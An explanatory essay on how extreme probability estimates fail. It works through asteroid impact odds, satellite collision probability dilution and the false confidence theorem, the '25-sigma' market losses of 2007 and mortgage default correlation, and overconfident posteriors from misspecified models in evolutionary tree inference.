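Lotteries expose a limit of Yudkowsky's million-statement test, as commenters on *Advancing Certainty* noticed. Hardly anyone could make a million unrelated claims with only one error. If that meant nobody could be more than 99.9999% sure that a ticket will lose, a ticket would be a bargain whenever the jackpot exceeded a million times its price. One commenter answered that a mistake in working out the odds is not evidence that the ticket will win. The test measures how reliable a person's reasoning is, which largely determines the all-in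 probability for an argument about colliders but barely matters for a lottery ticket.

### Asteroid 2024 YR4

Asteroids are a less obvious case than lotteries, because nobody draws them at random. An asteroid either is on course to hit the Earth or isn't, and the probability describes how well astronomers know its orbit. They measure its position against the stars on several nights and fit an orbit to the measurements. Each measurement has a small error, so many slightly different orbits fit. A computer follows a range of these orbits forward under the gravity of the Sun and planets. The impact probability is the share of them that hit the Earth, with better-fitting orbits given more weight. Small differences in speed build up over the years and stretch the possible positions into a long, thin strip.

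Astronomers using a telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. It is about 60 metres across, large enough to devastate a city, and some of the orbits that fitted the first observations hit Earth on 22 December 2032. NASA's estimate of the impact probability passed 1% in late January 2025 and peaked at 3.1% on 18 February, the highest it had recorded for an object of that size or larger. The European Space Agency's estimate peaked at 2.8%. NASA's figure then fell to 1.5% on 19 February, 0.28% on 20 February and 0.004% on 24 February.

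The rise came from the geometry. Suppose the strip of possible positions is a million kilometres long, every point on it is equally likely, and the Earth, about 13,000 kilometres across, lies somewhere along it. The Earth covers 1.3% of the strip, so the impact probability is 1.3%. If new observations shorten the strip to 400,000 kilometres and the Earth is still on it, the probability rises to a little over 3%. If further observations shorten the strip again and the Earth is no longer on it, the probability collapses.

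Astronomers should not have expected the rise, because if their estimates are accurate, an asteroid with a 1% chance of impact has at most about a one in three chance of ever reaching 3%. Suppose they find 300 asteroids that each have a 1% chance of impact. About three will hit, and the probability for those three must pass 3% on its way to 100%. If the later estimates are also accurate, at most about 100 of the 300 can reach 3%, and around 97 of those will miss.

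The strip still included the Moon after it no longer included the Earth. NASA put the chance of a lunar impact at 1.7% in late February 2025 and at 4.3% by June, after observations with the James Webb Space Telescope. Further observations with the same telescope in February 2026 ruled out a lunar impact too. The asteroid should miss the Moon by more than 20,000 kilometres.

We can trust these near-zero figures for reasons that don't apply to the collider bounds. The theory of gravity behind them has passed centuries of tests on other bodies, and each new observation of the asteroid tests a prediction of its position in the sky. Most importantly, if 2024 YR4 had been on course to hit the Earth, the same observations would have raised the probability towards 100%.

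### How poor tracking hides a collision course

Satellite operators make a similar calculation when two objects in orbit are about to pass close to each other. The objects usually pass so fast that their relative path is almost a straight line, and only the plane at right angles to that line matters. A collision happens if their centres come within a distance R in this plane, where R is the sum of their radii. Let d be the predicted miss distance and s the standard error of the prediction in each direction. If the errors follow a bell curve and s is much larger than R, the probability per unit of area at the point of collision is exp(−d²/2s²) ÷ 2πs². Multiplying by the target's area, πR², gives the collision probability:

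P ≈ (R²/2s²) exp(−d²/2s²)

A larger error s has two opposite effects. It makes a big mistake in the prediction more likely, which raises the exponential term, but it also spreads the probability over a wider area, so less of it falls on the target. For a predicted miss, P rises until s reaches about 0.7 times d and then falls. For a predicted direct hit, it only falls. With R = 10 metres, the formula gives these probabilities:

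| Position error s | Predicted direct hit | Predicted miss by 1 km |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 5 × 10⁻³ | 10⁻²⁴ |
| 200 m | 1.25 × 10⁻³ | 5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 700 m | 10⁻⁴ | 4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1 km | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10 km | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |

Engineers call this fall in probability at large errors probability dilution. When s is 10 kilometres, a predicted direct hit and a predicted miss by a kilometre give the same probability, one in two million. The operator would have known before looking at any data that the probability could not be higher. Hejduk, Snow and Newman, in *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for “Dilution Region” Events*, compare this to two cars in a large parking lot. We can be confident that the cars aren't side by side if we know they are at opposite ends. If we know only that both are somewhere in the lot, they are still unlikely to be side by side, but we don't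 know where in the lot they are.

The 10⁻²⁴ in the table has the opposite weakness. It depends on a bell curve still describing the errors ten standard deviations out, and Bailey's data on scientific measurements give no reason to believe that it does. But if the analyst's only mistake is misjudging the size of the error, the geometry keeps the probability for a predicted miss of 1 kilometre to at most about 4 × 10⁻⁵. If the chance of that mistake is one in a thousand, the overall probability is at most about 4 × 10⁻⁸, which is far more than 10⁻²⁴ but still very small.

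Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017), in *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem*, point out that dilution would make sense if the satellites' paths were random. If two satellites are sure to collide and a faulty thruster pushes one of them hard in a random direction, the push probably saves them, but recalculating their paths from worse data doesn't make them any safer. They also show that the problem is common. When s is ten times R, an analyst always calculates at least a 99.5% chance of safety, whatever the tracking data. In practice, errors are often hundreds of metres, and can grow to kilometres when the analyst looks more than a week ahead.

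NASA often uses a collision probability of one in 10,000 as the threshold for moving a satellite. With R = 10 metres and an error above about 700 metres, even a predicted direct hit won't reach that threshold. In *Issues with Satellite Collision Risk Aggregation*, Morris, Hejduk and Newman approximate the share of real collision courses that would reach a threshold T as 1 − 2Ts²/R², where the error s is the same in both directions. At NASA's threshold, an error of 500 metres gives 50%. Using tracking data from one day before each close approach in 2021–2024, they estimated that 71% of collision courses would reach the threshold for NASA's Terra satellite, but only 39% for the Fermi space telescope. More would reach a lower threshold, but the share would still vary with the quality of the tracking.

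### The false confidence theorem

Balch and colleagues argued that dilution results from a general defect in using probabilities to describe what we don't know. Their theorem covers any posterior distribution over a continuous quantity, provided its density almost always has a finite peak, as most do in practice. Whatever the quantity's true value, there is a false statement about it that will receive at least 99% posterior probability in at least 99% of possible data sets. The same holds for any other probability and frequency below 100%.

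The proof uses the fact that the probability inside any region is at most the peak density multiplied by the region's size. The peak density stays below some ceiling in 99% of data sets, and one can draw a region around the true value so small that the ceiling multiplied by the region's size is 1%. In those data sets, the region gets a probability of at most 1%, so the false statement "the true value lies outside this region" gets at least 99%. More data doesn't remove the problem, because one can always draw a smaller region.

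Balch and colleagues blamed the rule that the probabilities of a statement and its denial must add up to one. With poor tracking, an analyst has little reason to believe a collision will happen, and the rule turns that into strong belief in safety. They concluded that "the frequentists are right and the Bayesians are wrong" about whether to give probabilities to events that aren't random. Frequentists judge a method by how often it errs over repeated data, and many refuse to give a probability to a fixed but unknown fact.

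### Bayesian replies

One reply is that the theorem is trivial. A commenter on *The false confidence theorem and Bayesian reasoning*, a LessWrong post that defends the theorem's importance, compared it to drawing a tiny circle around a bullet hole. Before the shot, anyone would reasonably have been almost certain that the bullet would land outside that circle. Martin, who helped prove the theorem, concedes in *Which statistical hypotheses are afflicted with false confidence?* (2024) that it shows only that such false statements exist, without identifying them.

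But the affected statements can matter. For satellites, the size of the objects fixes the small region in advance. Carmichael and Williams (2018), in *An exposition of the false confidence theorem*, found severe cases of false confidence when analysts combine several unknowns into a product or a ratio. In one example, an analyst estimates the ratio of two averages, 0.1 and 0.01, from 100 noisy measurements of each. The true ratio is 10. In more than 80% of simulated data sets, the posterior gave at least 95% probability to the false statement that the ratio is below 6 or above 14.

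A stronger reply is that a low probability is correct when the tracking is poor. Very few pairs of satellites collide, so someone who knows almost nothing about a particular pair should think a collision unlikely. Commenters on the LessWrong post added that a Bayesian wouldn't discard good data in favour of bad. If a sensor starts to fail while a satellite seems to be on a collision course, the earlier readings still count, so the operator still becomes alarmed, but more slowly.

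Much of the dispute arises because Bayesians and frequentists judge a collision probability differently. Bayesians ask how many approaches assigned that probability end in a collision, while frequentists ask how many collision courses are assigned it. Suppose that ten million close approaches each have a collision probability of 5 × 10⁻⁷, and that the prior behind the figure is right. About five will end in a collision, so the figure is accurate over the whole group, but an operator who acts only above one in 10,000 won't act on any of those five.

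The Bayesian answer is only as reliable as its prior. Elkantassi and Davison (2021) show in *Space Oddity?* that the standard formula treats every possible miss, over an infinite plane, as equally likely beforehand. In effect, this assumes that the other object will pass infinitely far away. According to *A possibility-theoretic solution to Basu's Bayesian--frequentist via media* (2023), false confidence doesn't arise if the prior probabilities are real and belong to the model, but an artificial prior doesn't guarantee this.

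*Inference on the Miss Distance in a Conjunction* (2025) considers a more sensible prior, limited to the volume that operators search for close approaches, and finds that it hardly changes the probability in most cases. The geometry suggests why, since a target with a radius of 10 metres takes up only a millionth of the area if the other object could pass anywhere within 10 kilometres. So the low figure in the bottom row of the table is roughly what someone should believe before any tracking, and reading it as a result of the tracking is a mistake.

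It is less clear whether the standard probabilities match real collision rates. Morris and colleagues added them up for two satellites and compared the totals with a model of the debris in orbit. The total for one satellite agreed with the model, but the total for the other implied a much higher risk. The usual prior should, if anything, make the risk look too low, so either the probabilities or the debris model must be wrong for that satellite.

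### What a safer rule costs

Frequentist methods can limit how often a collision is missed. Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020), in *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, simulated two satellites that only just collide. As the tracking became noisier, the Bayesian calculation gave ever higher confidence in safety. Their alternative wrongly gave more than 95% confidence in safety in only 5% of data sets, whatever the noise. Balch and colleagues proposed drawing an ellipsoid around each satellite's estimated position, large enough to contain its true position with high confidence, and moving a satellite whenever the two ellipsoids overlap. If the ellipsoids extend four standard deviations, the chance of missing a collision is at most 0.227%, provided the errors follow a bell curve and are unbiased.

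These methods lead to far more manoeuvres. Hejduk and colleagues studied poorly tracked approaches to twelve NASA satellites in 2017 and 2018. One day ahead, the usual threshold would have required 33 manoeuvres, while a version of the ellipsoid rule with 95% confidence would have required 335. Manoeuvres interrupt a satellite's work and carry risks, such as a stuck thruster. Hejduk and colleagues also estimated that operators could track only about 5% of the debris large enough to destroy a satellite, so operators already accepted most of the risk without being able to see it. They recommended using the same threshold for poorly tracked approaches as for any others. In their scheme, a probability below the threshold means "safe" if the tracking is good and "no conclusion" if it is poor, and operators don't move the satellite in either case.

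## The market losses of August 2007: an event the model had all but ruled out

Satellite operators almost never see the collisions whose probabilities they calculate, but in August 2007 some investors saw an event that their models had all but ruled out. The losses hit hedge funds that used computer models to pick shares, buying some and betting against others to cancel out the market's general ups and downs. One of Goldman Sachs's funds reportedly lost more than 30% of its value in a week. Goldman's finance chief, David Viniar, told the *Financial Times* that the bank was seeing "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row".

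The standard deviation, which traders call sigma, measures the typical size of a fund's daily swings. Commentators repeated a claim that a 25-sigma loss should happen once in 100,000 years. *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?* (Dowd, Cotter and colleagues, 2008) calculates how often large losses should occur under the normal distribution, or bell curve. A loss of at least 5 sigma should occur on one trading day in about 14,000 years, and a loss of 8 sigma less than once in the age of the universe. For 25 sigma, the daily probability is about 3 × 10⁻¹³⁸, or one day in 10¹³⁵ years, which the paper compares to winning the British national lottery 21 or 22 times in a row.

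### Thin and heavy tails

The normal distribution gives such tiny numbers because its tail is thin. At x standard deviations from the average, its density is proportional to exp(−x²/2), so each further standard deviation reduces it by a larger factor than the last. In a heavy tail the probability falls much more slowly, often as a power of x. Student's t distribution is a bell-shaped curve with such a tail, and a parameter called its degrees of freedom sets how heavy the tail is. With three degrees of freedom and the same variance as the normal, the probability of a loss beyond x standard deviations is about 0.21/x³ when x is large. Going from 10 to 20 sigma therefore divides the probability by about 8, compared with about 10⁶⁵ under the normal distribution.

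| Loss of at least | Normal distribution | Student t, three degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|
| 2 sigma | 1 day in 44 | 1 day in 49 |
| 3 sigma | 1 in 741 | 1 in 144 |
| 5 sigma | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 620 |
| 10 sigma | 1 in 10²³ | 1 in 4,800 |
| 25 sigma | 1 in 3 × 10¹³⁷ | 1 in 74,000 |

The normal and t distributions give almost the same probability for a 2-sigma day, but for a 25-sigma day their probabilities differ by a factor of more than 10¹³². The t distribution gives a 25-sigma day a probability of about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵, or about one such day in 300 years of trading.

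Dowd and colleagues anticipated that someone would defend the banks by citing heavy tails, and called this "true but irrelevant", because a probability of 10⁻³⁶ is no more believable than one of 10⁻¹³⁶. The table shows that a heavy tail can change the probability by much more than that. But bad luck is still no excuse, because a bank can plan for a loss that a plausible model predicts every few centuries.

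Share indices show the same problem without relying on one executive's remark. *Evaluating probabilities without model risk* (2025) fits a normal distribution to 2,013 daily returns of the Dow Jones index from 2015 to 2022. The fitted distribution gives a one-day fall of more than 10%, measured on a logarithmic scale, a probability of 1.46 × 10⁻¹⁷. The index fell that far twice in March 2020, and the model gives this probability even though both falls were in the data used to fit it. A t distribution with three degrees of freedom and the same mean and variance gives a probability of about one in 2,900, or an expected 0.7 such falls in 2,013 days.

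### What one such day does to a prior

Suppose an investor is nearly certain of the normal model and gives the heavy-tailed one a prior probability of one in a million, and then a 25-sigma daily loss occurs. The loss is about 4 × 10¹³² times as probable under the heavy-tailed model as under the normal one, so the posterior odds are about 4 × 10¹²⁶ to 1 in favour of the heavy-tailed model. The normal model would remain the more probable one only if the investor's prior for the heavy-tailed model had been below about 2 × 10⁻¹³³. If that prior had been exactly zero, in violation of Cromwell's rule, the loss would not have changed the investor's belief at all.

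Nassim Taleb, a former options trader, did the same calculation for Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that collapsed in 1998. At least two of its partners called the loss a "10 sigma" event. Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) compares the normal model with a t distribution that gives such an event a probability of one in 203. After the loss, someone who had been 99.9999% sure of the normal model should give it a probability of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵. Taleb compares this to measuring a table with a ruler of doubtful accuracy, where an absurd result is a reason to check the ruler.

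Viniar did say the losses make you "reassess how big the extreme moves can be". But in January 2015 his successor described a jump in the Swiss franc as "something like a 20-plus standard deviation move", according to Business Standard's *Fat-tailed statements*.

### Why the rival is not proved

The enormous odds compare only two models, and both could be wrong. If days are independent, the t distribution gives three 25-sigma losses in a row a probability of about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁵, or less than once in a trillion years. If "several days in a row" is literally true, we should therefore reject this version of the heavy-tailed model too.

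A single huge loss doesn't prove that the tail is heavy. *Heavy Tailed Distributions in Finance* (2015) points out that if a distribution has one peak and a finite variance, the probability of a deviation of at least d sigma in either direction can be as high as 4/(9d²). For 25 sigma that is about one in 1,400, roughly 26 times the probability under the t distribution. The distribution that reaches this limit has almost all its probability at the centre, with the rest spread evenly out to 37.5 sigma on either side and none beyond that.

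Another possibility is that the standard deviation was wrong. Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, simulated a simple strategy similar to those of the funds that lost money. Each day, it buys the previous day's losing shares and bets against the winners. It lost 2.86% on 9 August, which is 5.5 times the strategy's daily standard deviation in 2006 but only 1.7 times its daily standard deviation in 2000, when markets were more volatile. If the standard deviation can change that much, a series of normal distributions with different standard deviations can produce the same record of returns as a heavy-tailed distribution. Taleb concedes that this is always possible for a finite set of data, but considers such models inadequate because they explain extreme moves only after the fact.

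Khandani and Lo suspected that at least one large fund had to sell its holdings quickly, perhaps to cover losses on mortgages. In their account, its trades moved prices against other funds with similar positions. Those funds cut their positions too, which moved prices further, so one day's losses helped cause the next day's. On 10 August prices swung back and the simulated strategy gained 5.92%, leaving it down only 0.43% for the week. A forced sale would explain this rebound better than a lasting change in the companies' value. Khandani and Lo had only indirect evidence and called their account tentative.

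If this explanation is right, the tail was heavy because the funds' bets were not independent. People usually expect a bell curve because the sum of many small, independent influences is approximately normal. A fund with several hundred positions seems to fit that description until other funds sell the same shares at once.

### Defaults that came together

The mortgage market depended even more directly on how likely losses were to coincide. *The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2008) explains how banks made safe investments out of risky ones. A bank pools three bonds, each with a 10% chance of default, and sells three claims on the pool. The junior claim takes the first loss, and the senior claim fails only if all three bonds default. The probability of that is 0.1% if the defaults are independent, but 10% if the bonds always default together.

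A senior claim on nine bonds, each with a 10% chance of default, fails only if all nine default. The probability of that is one in a billion if the defaults are independent and 10% if they are perfectly correlated. An analyst who gives perfect correlation a 1% chance, and otherwise assumes independence, should therefore put the risk at about one in a thousand, a million times the figure from independence alone.

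Real pools held thousands of mortgages, and rating agencies graded the claims on them from AAA, the safest, downwards. *The Credit Crisis as a Problem in the Sociology of Knowledge* (MacKenzie, 2011) compares the three-year default rates that Standard & Poor's software assumed in June 2006 with what had happened by July 2009 to securities issued between 2005 and 2007. These securities were backed by subprime mortgages, which are loans to borrowers with poor credit.

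| Rating | Assumed default rate | Observed default rate | Observed ÷ assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | 0.008% | 0.10% | 12 |
| AA | 0.042% | 8.16% | 190 |
| A | 0.088% | 29.21% | 330 |
| BBB | 0.488% | 56.10% | 115 |

We can't tell from these figures whether the agency underestimated the average risk of default or how much defaults would coincide. The same fall in house prices hit all the securities, so they are closer to one observation than to thousands. Both errors probably contributed. Lenders had become less careful, and Coval and colleagues cite an investment firm's discovery that another agency, Fitch, used a model in which house prices only rose.

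Most of the AAA securities in the table survived. AAA claims failed far more often one layer up, in collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), which banks created by pooling the lower-rated pieces of many mortgage securities and selling new claims on the pools. The usual calculation assumed a correlation of about 0.3 between the pieces. According to MacKenzie, around 2006 a few specialists at one agency calculated the correlation from the underlying mortgages and got about 0.8. They weren't responsible for rating these products and thought their own method simplistic, so they never wrote it up. Over 80% of these CDOs issued in 2007 later declared an event of default, which typically meant that the pool was no longer worth enough to cover the claims originally rated AAA.

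A simulation by Coval and colleagues shows why the second layer was fragile. They raised the five-year default probability of the underlying bonds from 5% to 10%. The expected payoff of the senior claim in the first layer fell by only 0.01%, while a second-layer claim that had also been rated AAA lost half its expected payoff.

The models were only partly at fault. *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* examines 916 CDOs and finds that the AAA portions were on average 12.1% larger than a rating agency's own model implied. Moody's also admitted in 2008 that a software bug had led it to give AAA ratings to billions of dollars' worth of products.

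### From the probability of a loss to its size

Even an accurate probability of a crash doesn't tell an investor how much to expect to lose. *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (Taleb, 2019) compares the probability that a loss passes some threshold, multiplied by the threshold, with the expected loss from all outcomes beyond the threshold, which also counts how far losses go past it. Under a normal distribution, the expected loss is only 6% larger than the product for a one-in-10,000 event. If the probability of exceeding x falls as x to the power −α, the expected loss is α/(α − 1) times the product. That factor is 1.5 when α is 3, as in the t distribution above, but 11 when α is 1.1. Someone who has the right probability but takes α to be 1.5 when it is 1.1 will underestimate the expected loss almost fourfold.

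Taleb cites Morgan Stanley, which tried in 2007 to protect itself against a collapse in the property market. Its position made money in a mild decline but lost money in a severe one, so the bank lost $10 billion on the hedge even though it was right that a crisis was coming.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) used this to attack forecasting tournaments in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, writing that "small errors in probability translate into large changes in payoffs". Suppose a disaster has a probability of 2 in 10,000 and a forecaster says 1 in 10,000. Tournaments usually use the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The mistake worsens the score by an average of only 10⁻⁸ but halves the estimated expected loss. Taleb and colleagues called it a "masquerade"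 to assess extreme risks with superforecasters, the generalists who do best in such tournaments. They preferred extreme value theory, which estimates the shape of a tail from the largest observations, and strong precautions against harms that can spread and multiply.

Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research made superforecasters known, replied with two colleagues in *False Dichotomy Alert* (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022). They say that the tournaments were meant to help intelligence analysts, never to measure tails, and that the organisers chose questions whose answers experts thought had a probability between 10% and 90%. Tetlock and colleagues also argue that precaution requires probabilities, because unless somebody judges which worst cases are too unlikely to bother with, anyone with a frightening story can block any technology. Their example is the Large Hadron Collider. In their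 rough illustration, even forecasters as skilled as superforecasters would have to raise the alarm in 90% of harmless cases to catch 99% of real threats.

In *The Probability Conflation*, Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023) denied that the two approaches complement each other. They asked what practical difference it would make to refine the estimated chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17%. But expected loss depends on the probability of passing the threshold, so a better estimate of that probability helps anyone who also knows the shape of the tail.

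Such an estimate is hard to get for very rare events. Tetlock and colleagues accept that there are sound statistical reasons to expect their methods' benefit to shrink towards zero as events become rarer, and say that nobody has tested where this happens. Checking a forecaster's one-in-10,000 predictions would take tens of thousands of resolved questions. Extreme value theory needs less data to estimate the shape of a tail, but it assumes that future disasters will come from the same process as past ones. Taleb and colleagues themselves warned in 2020 that growing global travel makes the historical intervals between pandemics a poor guide to the current risk.

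## Evolutionary trees: near-certainty from models that are equally wrong

The losses of August 2007 could make an investor nearly certain of a heavy-tailed model that might itself be wrong. Biologists who reconstruct the family trees of species have the same problem. They compare many possible trees under the same simplified model of how DNA changes, and often assign one tree a posterior probability near 1.

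A biologist starts by lining up the same stretch of DNA from several species, so that each column, or site, shows the letter each species has at that position. A tree gives the order in which the species split, and its branch lengths represent amounts of change. An evolutionary model gives the rules of change, such as how often an A turns into a G. The tree, branch lengths and model together determine a probability for each column, and multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of all the data. Averaging over possible branch lengths and applying Bayes' theorem then gives each tree's posterior probability. If we ignore the position of the root, four species allow only three trees, but fourteen allow more than 300 billion. A program therefore moves from tree to tree at random, visiting each in proportion to its posterior probability.

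In 1996, Ziheng Yang helped publish the first such calculation, which gave a sensible tree of five great apes a probability of 0.9999 from only 739 sites. Yang and Zhu call that probability uncomfortably high in *The good, the bad, and the ugly* (2018). Posteriors of 100% are now so common that many biologists report only the lower ones. Biologists grew suspicious because some of these near-certain trees contradicted each other. A set of proteins could strongly support one tree while the DNA that encodes them supported another, and changing the evolutionary model or the choice of species could also produce strong support for a conflicting tree. At most one of the conflicting trees can be right, so some of these posteriors had to be badly wrong, even if nobody knew which.

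Posteriors also looked high compared with the bootstrap, an older measure of support. The bootstrap makes new data sets by drawing sites at random from the data, with repeats, and counts how often the best-fitting tree for each contains a given branch. Mar, Harlow and Ragan (2005), in *Bayesian and maximum likelihood phylogenetic analyses of protein sequence data*, found that posteriors reached 100% where bootstrap support was only around 80%. Extreme posteriors are still normal. In *Likelihood-free inference of phylogenetic tree posterior distributions* (2025), most branches appeared in either all or none of the trees sampled by a standard program. Such extreme posteriors can be justified, since enough DNA can settle a branch.

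### Two wrong models of a fair coin

Yang and Zhu use a fair coin to explain the problem. A statistician considers only two models, one with a 0.4 probability of heads and one with a 0.6 probability, and gives each a prior of one half. Heads are 1.5 times as probable under the 0.6 model, and tails are 1.5 times as probable under the 0.4 model, so each toss moves the log odds up or down by ln 1.5, or 0.405. If there are k more heads than tails, the odds are 1.5ᵏ to 1 in favour of the 0.6 model.

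A fair coin favours neither model, but heads and tails rarely balance exactly, and the typical gap between them grows with the square root of the number of tosses. After 10,000 tosses the gap is about 67 or more half the time, and a gap of 67 favours one model by a factor of 1.5⁶⁷, or nearly 10¹². The statistician is then almost certain of one model, but which one is due to chance. The last column of the table gives Yang and Zhu's figures for how often the posterior stays moderate.

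| Tosses | Typical gap | Typical odds for the leading model | Both models keep at least 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 21 | 6,000 to 1 | 27% of experiments |
| 10,000 | 67 | 10¹² to 1 | 8.8% |
| 100,000 | 213 | 4 × 10³⁷ to 1 | 2.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 674 | 6 × 10¹¹⁸ to 1 | 0.9% |

More data makes this worse because the odds depend on the difference between the numbers of heads and tails, which tends to grow even as the share of heads approaches 50%. Suppose the 10,000 tosses include 5,034 heads, 68 more than the number of tails. The coin looks fair. Under the 0.6 model, the probability of so few heads is less than 10⁻⁸⁴, yet the odds favour that model by about 10¹² to 1 because the 0.4 model fits even worse.

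Cromwell's rule doesn't help, because both models already have positive priors and the true model isn't one of them. Trying a range of priors wouldn't help either, unless some favored one model over the other by a factor of about 10¹². Adding the true model, a fair coin, would help. Even with a prior of one in a billion, it would end up more than 10⁷³ times as probable as the 0.6 model.

### When models are equally wrong

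For more complicated models, Yang and Zhu measure wrongness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is the average log ratio of the data's true probability to their probability under the model, taken over data from the true process. It is zero for a correct model and 0.0204 per toss for both coin models. If a model has adjustable parameters, its divergence is the smallest value that any setting of them gives.

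Yang and Zhu analysed two equally wrong models with the same number of parameters, applied to independent observations. If the models make different predictions even at their best settings, each model's posterior probability approaches 1 in half of all large data sets and 0 in the other half, whether or not the models have adjustable parameters.

If the models make the same predictions at their best settings, the posterior settles neither at an extreme nor at one half. Suppose a weighing scale is accurate, but one model assumes it reads too high and the other assumes it reads too low. If both models assume the correct precision for the scale, the posterior is equally likely to end up anywhere between 0 and 1. If they overstate the precision, posteriors near 0 or 1 become more common.

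Exact ties are unusual, so near-ties matter more in practice. Suppose we replace the 0.4 model with a slightly better one of 0.42, which has a divergence of 0.0130. Each toss now moves the log odds towards the better model by 0.0074 on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.36. The total average movement grows in proportion to the number of tosses, while the standard deviation of the total grows only with the square root, so the two become equal after about 2,400 tosses.

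Yang and Zhu found that after 1,000 tosses, 14.8% of data sets give the worse model a posterior probability above 99%. The share is more than 1% between 36 and 11,611 tosses. They write that the method "becomes overconfident before it becomes reliable". This happens only if the models err in opposite directions. If both models set the probability of heads too low, one at 0.4 and the other at 0.42, the data favour 0.42.

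### Simulated trees

Yang and Zhu then simulated DNA from four species that had all split from their common ancestor at the same time, so that none of the three possible trees was right. Some sites changed faster than others, but the analysis assumed a single rate for all of them. This made the three trees equally wrong. As the sequences got longer, the share of data sets in which one tree had a posterior above 99% rose from 7.9% to 97%.

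They also simulated a case closer to real research, in which one tree was right but its inner branch was very short. The analysis again ignored the differences in rate. They created 1,000 data sets of each length.

| Sites | True tree below 1% | A wrong tree above 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8.3% | 3.8% |
| 10,000 | 25.0% | 16.6% |
| 100,000 | 10.2% | 9.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 0% | 0% |

With ten times as much DNA, near-certainty in a wrong tree became four times as common, and it disappeared only at a million sites. A biologist with 10,000 sites can't tell from the posterior alone whether more DNA would make this error more or less common.

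These simulations show how false near-certainty can arise, but not that it arose this way in any particular study. Another explanation is that neighbouring sites evolve together, so a model that treats them as independent counts the same evidence more than once. Yang and Zhu reply that this should cause the most trouble in protein-coding genes, but posteriors are more extreme for non-coding DNA. They also expect the true tree to be less wrong than its rivals. If the flaw in the evolutionary model favoured a wrong tree, more data would increase the support for that tree.

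### What the posterior converges to

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that even when the model is wrong, the posterior concentrates on a limited set of parameter values under certain conditions. If the set has several members, the posterior need not settle on any one of them. If the coin-tossing went on forever, the lead would keep changing, and the posterior would keep swinging between almost 0 and almost 1.

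Kleijn and van der Vaart proved in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) that, under broad conditions, the posterior concentrates near the candidates with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. A posterior near 1 therefore means that a model is probably the closest of those considered. *Comments on Limitations of Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation for Model Selection*, a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, points out that the closest model can still be arbitrarily far from the truth.

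The closest model may be good enough for some purposes. Kleijn and van der Vaart show that an analyst who fits a curve and wrongly assumes normally distributed errors can still approach the right curve, although the tail of the assumed error distribution stays wrong.

Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012) showed in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification* that the posterior can also be centred in the right place but have the wrong width. Suppose an analyst estimates an average from measurements whose standard deviation is 3 but assumes that it is 1. The 95% interval is then a third as wide as it should be and contains the true average only 49% of the time. More measurements shrink the interval but don't raise this percentage.

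### Detecting a bad model

Posterior probabilities only rank the models against each other. An analyst can check whether they are all bad with a posterior predictive check, which involves simulating new data from each fitted model and seeing whether the real data look unusual in comparison. The 0.6 model would almost always produce between 5,850 and 6,150 heads in 10,000 tosses, so 5,034 heads would rule it out, and the same check would rule out the 0.4 model. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends such checks for automated research systems, because a model can outperform the others and still be inadequate.

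A predictive check can show that a model is wrong but doesn't supply a better probability. Its result also depends on which feature of the data the analyst examines. For example, a check for correlation between successive tosses would not reveal a problem with the 0.6 model.

Calibration tests, another common check, can miss a bad model. They simulate data from the model and check whether the analysis recovers the values that produced them, so they can reveal a faulty calculation but not a difference between the model and nature. *Posterior simulation-based calibration tests of phylogenetic dating methods* describes an analysis of when horsefly species diverged. Calibration tests gave good results for the model's parameters, but predictive checks found a slight mismatch in the shape of the tree.

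Predictive checks are weakest for extreme probabilities, because they need data from the range where the model fails. A normal model of share prices can pass these checks on data from a few quiet years and still be badly wrong about a crash.

### Tempering and bagging

Other remedies limit the confidence a wrong model can produce, and they don't require finding the fault first. A tempered posterior raises the probability of the data to a power w below 1, so each observation counts as only a fraction of an observation. With w = 0.01, 5,034 heads give odds of only 1.3 to 1, so the 0.6 model gets a posterior of 57%. But a fixed w only delays the overconfidence, and after 100 million tosses the typical odds are back at 10¹² to 1.

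A coarsened posterior is based on how probable each model makes data close to the observed data, instead of exactly those data. Because it always allows for some mismatch, its confidence levels off as data accumulate. Setting w to 100 divided by the number of tosses has a similar effect. But the odds in favour of the 0.6 model would then level off at about 3,300 to 1 even if that model were right. Someone who doubts the model may want such a limit, but has to decide how high to set it. Jewson reviews methods for choosing w and notes that a single value generally can't correct the uncertainty of every parameter.

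*Generalised Bayesian distance-based phylogenetics for the genomics era* (2025) used a weight of this kind to test a faster way of calculating the probability of DNA data. The fast method was clearly misspecified at first, but not substantially so after it was rescaled to match the standard calculation. This result is evidence that the fast method agrees with the standard model of evolution, which may itself be wrong.

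Bagging applies the bootstrap's resampling to the posterior. An analyst draws about 100 new data sets from the original one, calculates the posterior for each, and averages the posteriors. With 5,034 heads, about three-quarters of the new data sets would have more heads than tails, so the bagged posterior for the 0.6 model is about 75%. If each new data set had only 1,000 tosses, the bagged posterior would be about 58%.

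*Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors* (Huggins and Miller, 2020) compares ordinary and bagged posteriors when the average evidence for the better model is twice as large as its random variation. The ordinary posterior still strongly favours the worse model in about one experiment in 50, while the bagged posterior gives it more than 90% probability in only about seven in 100,000.

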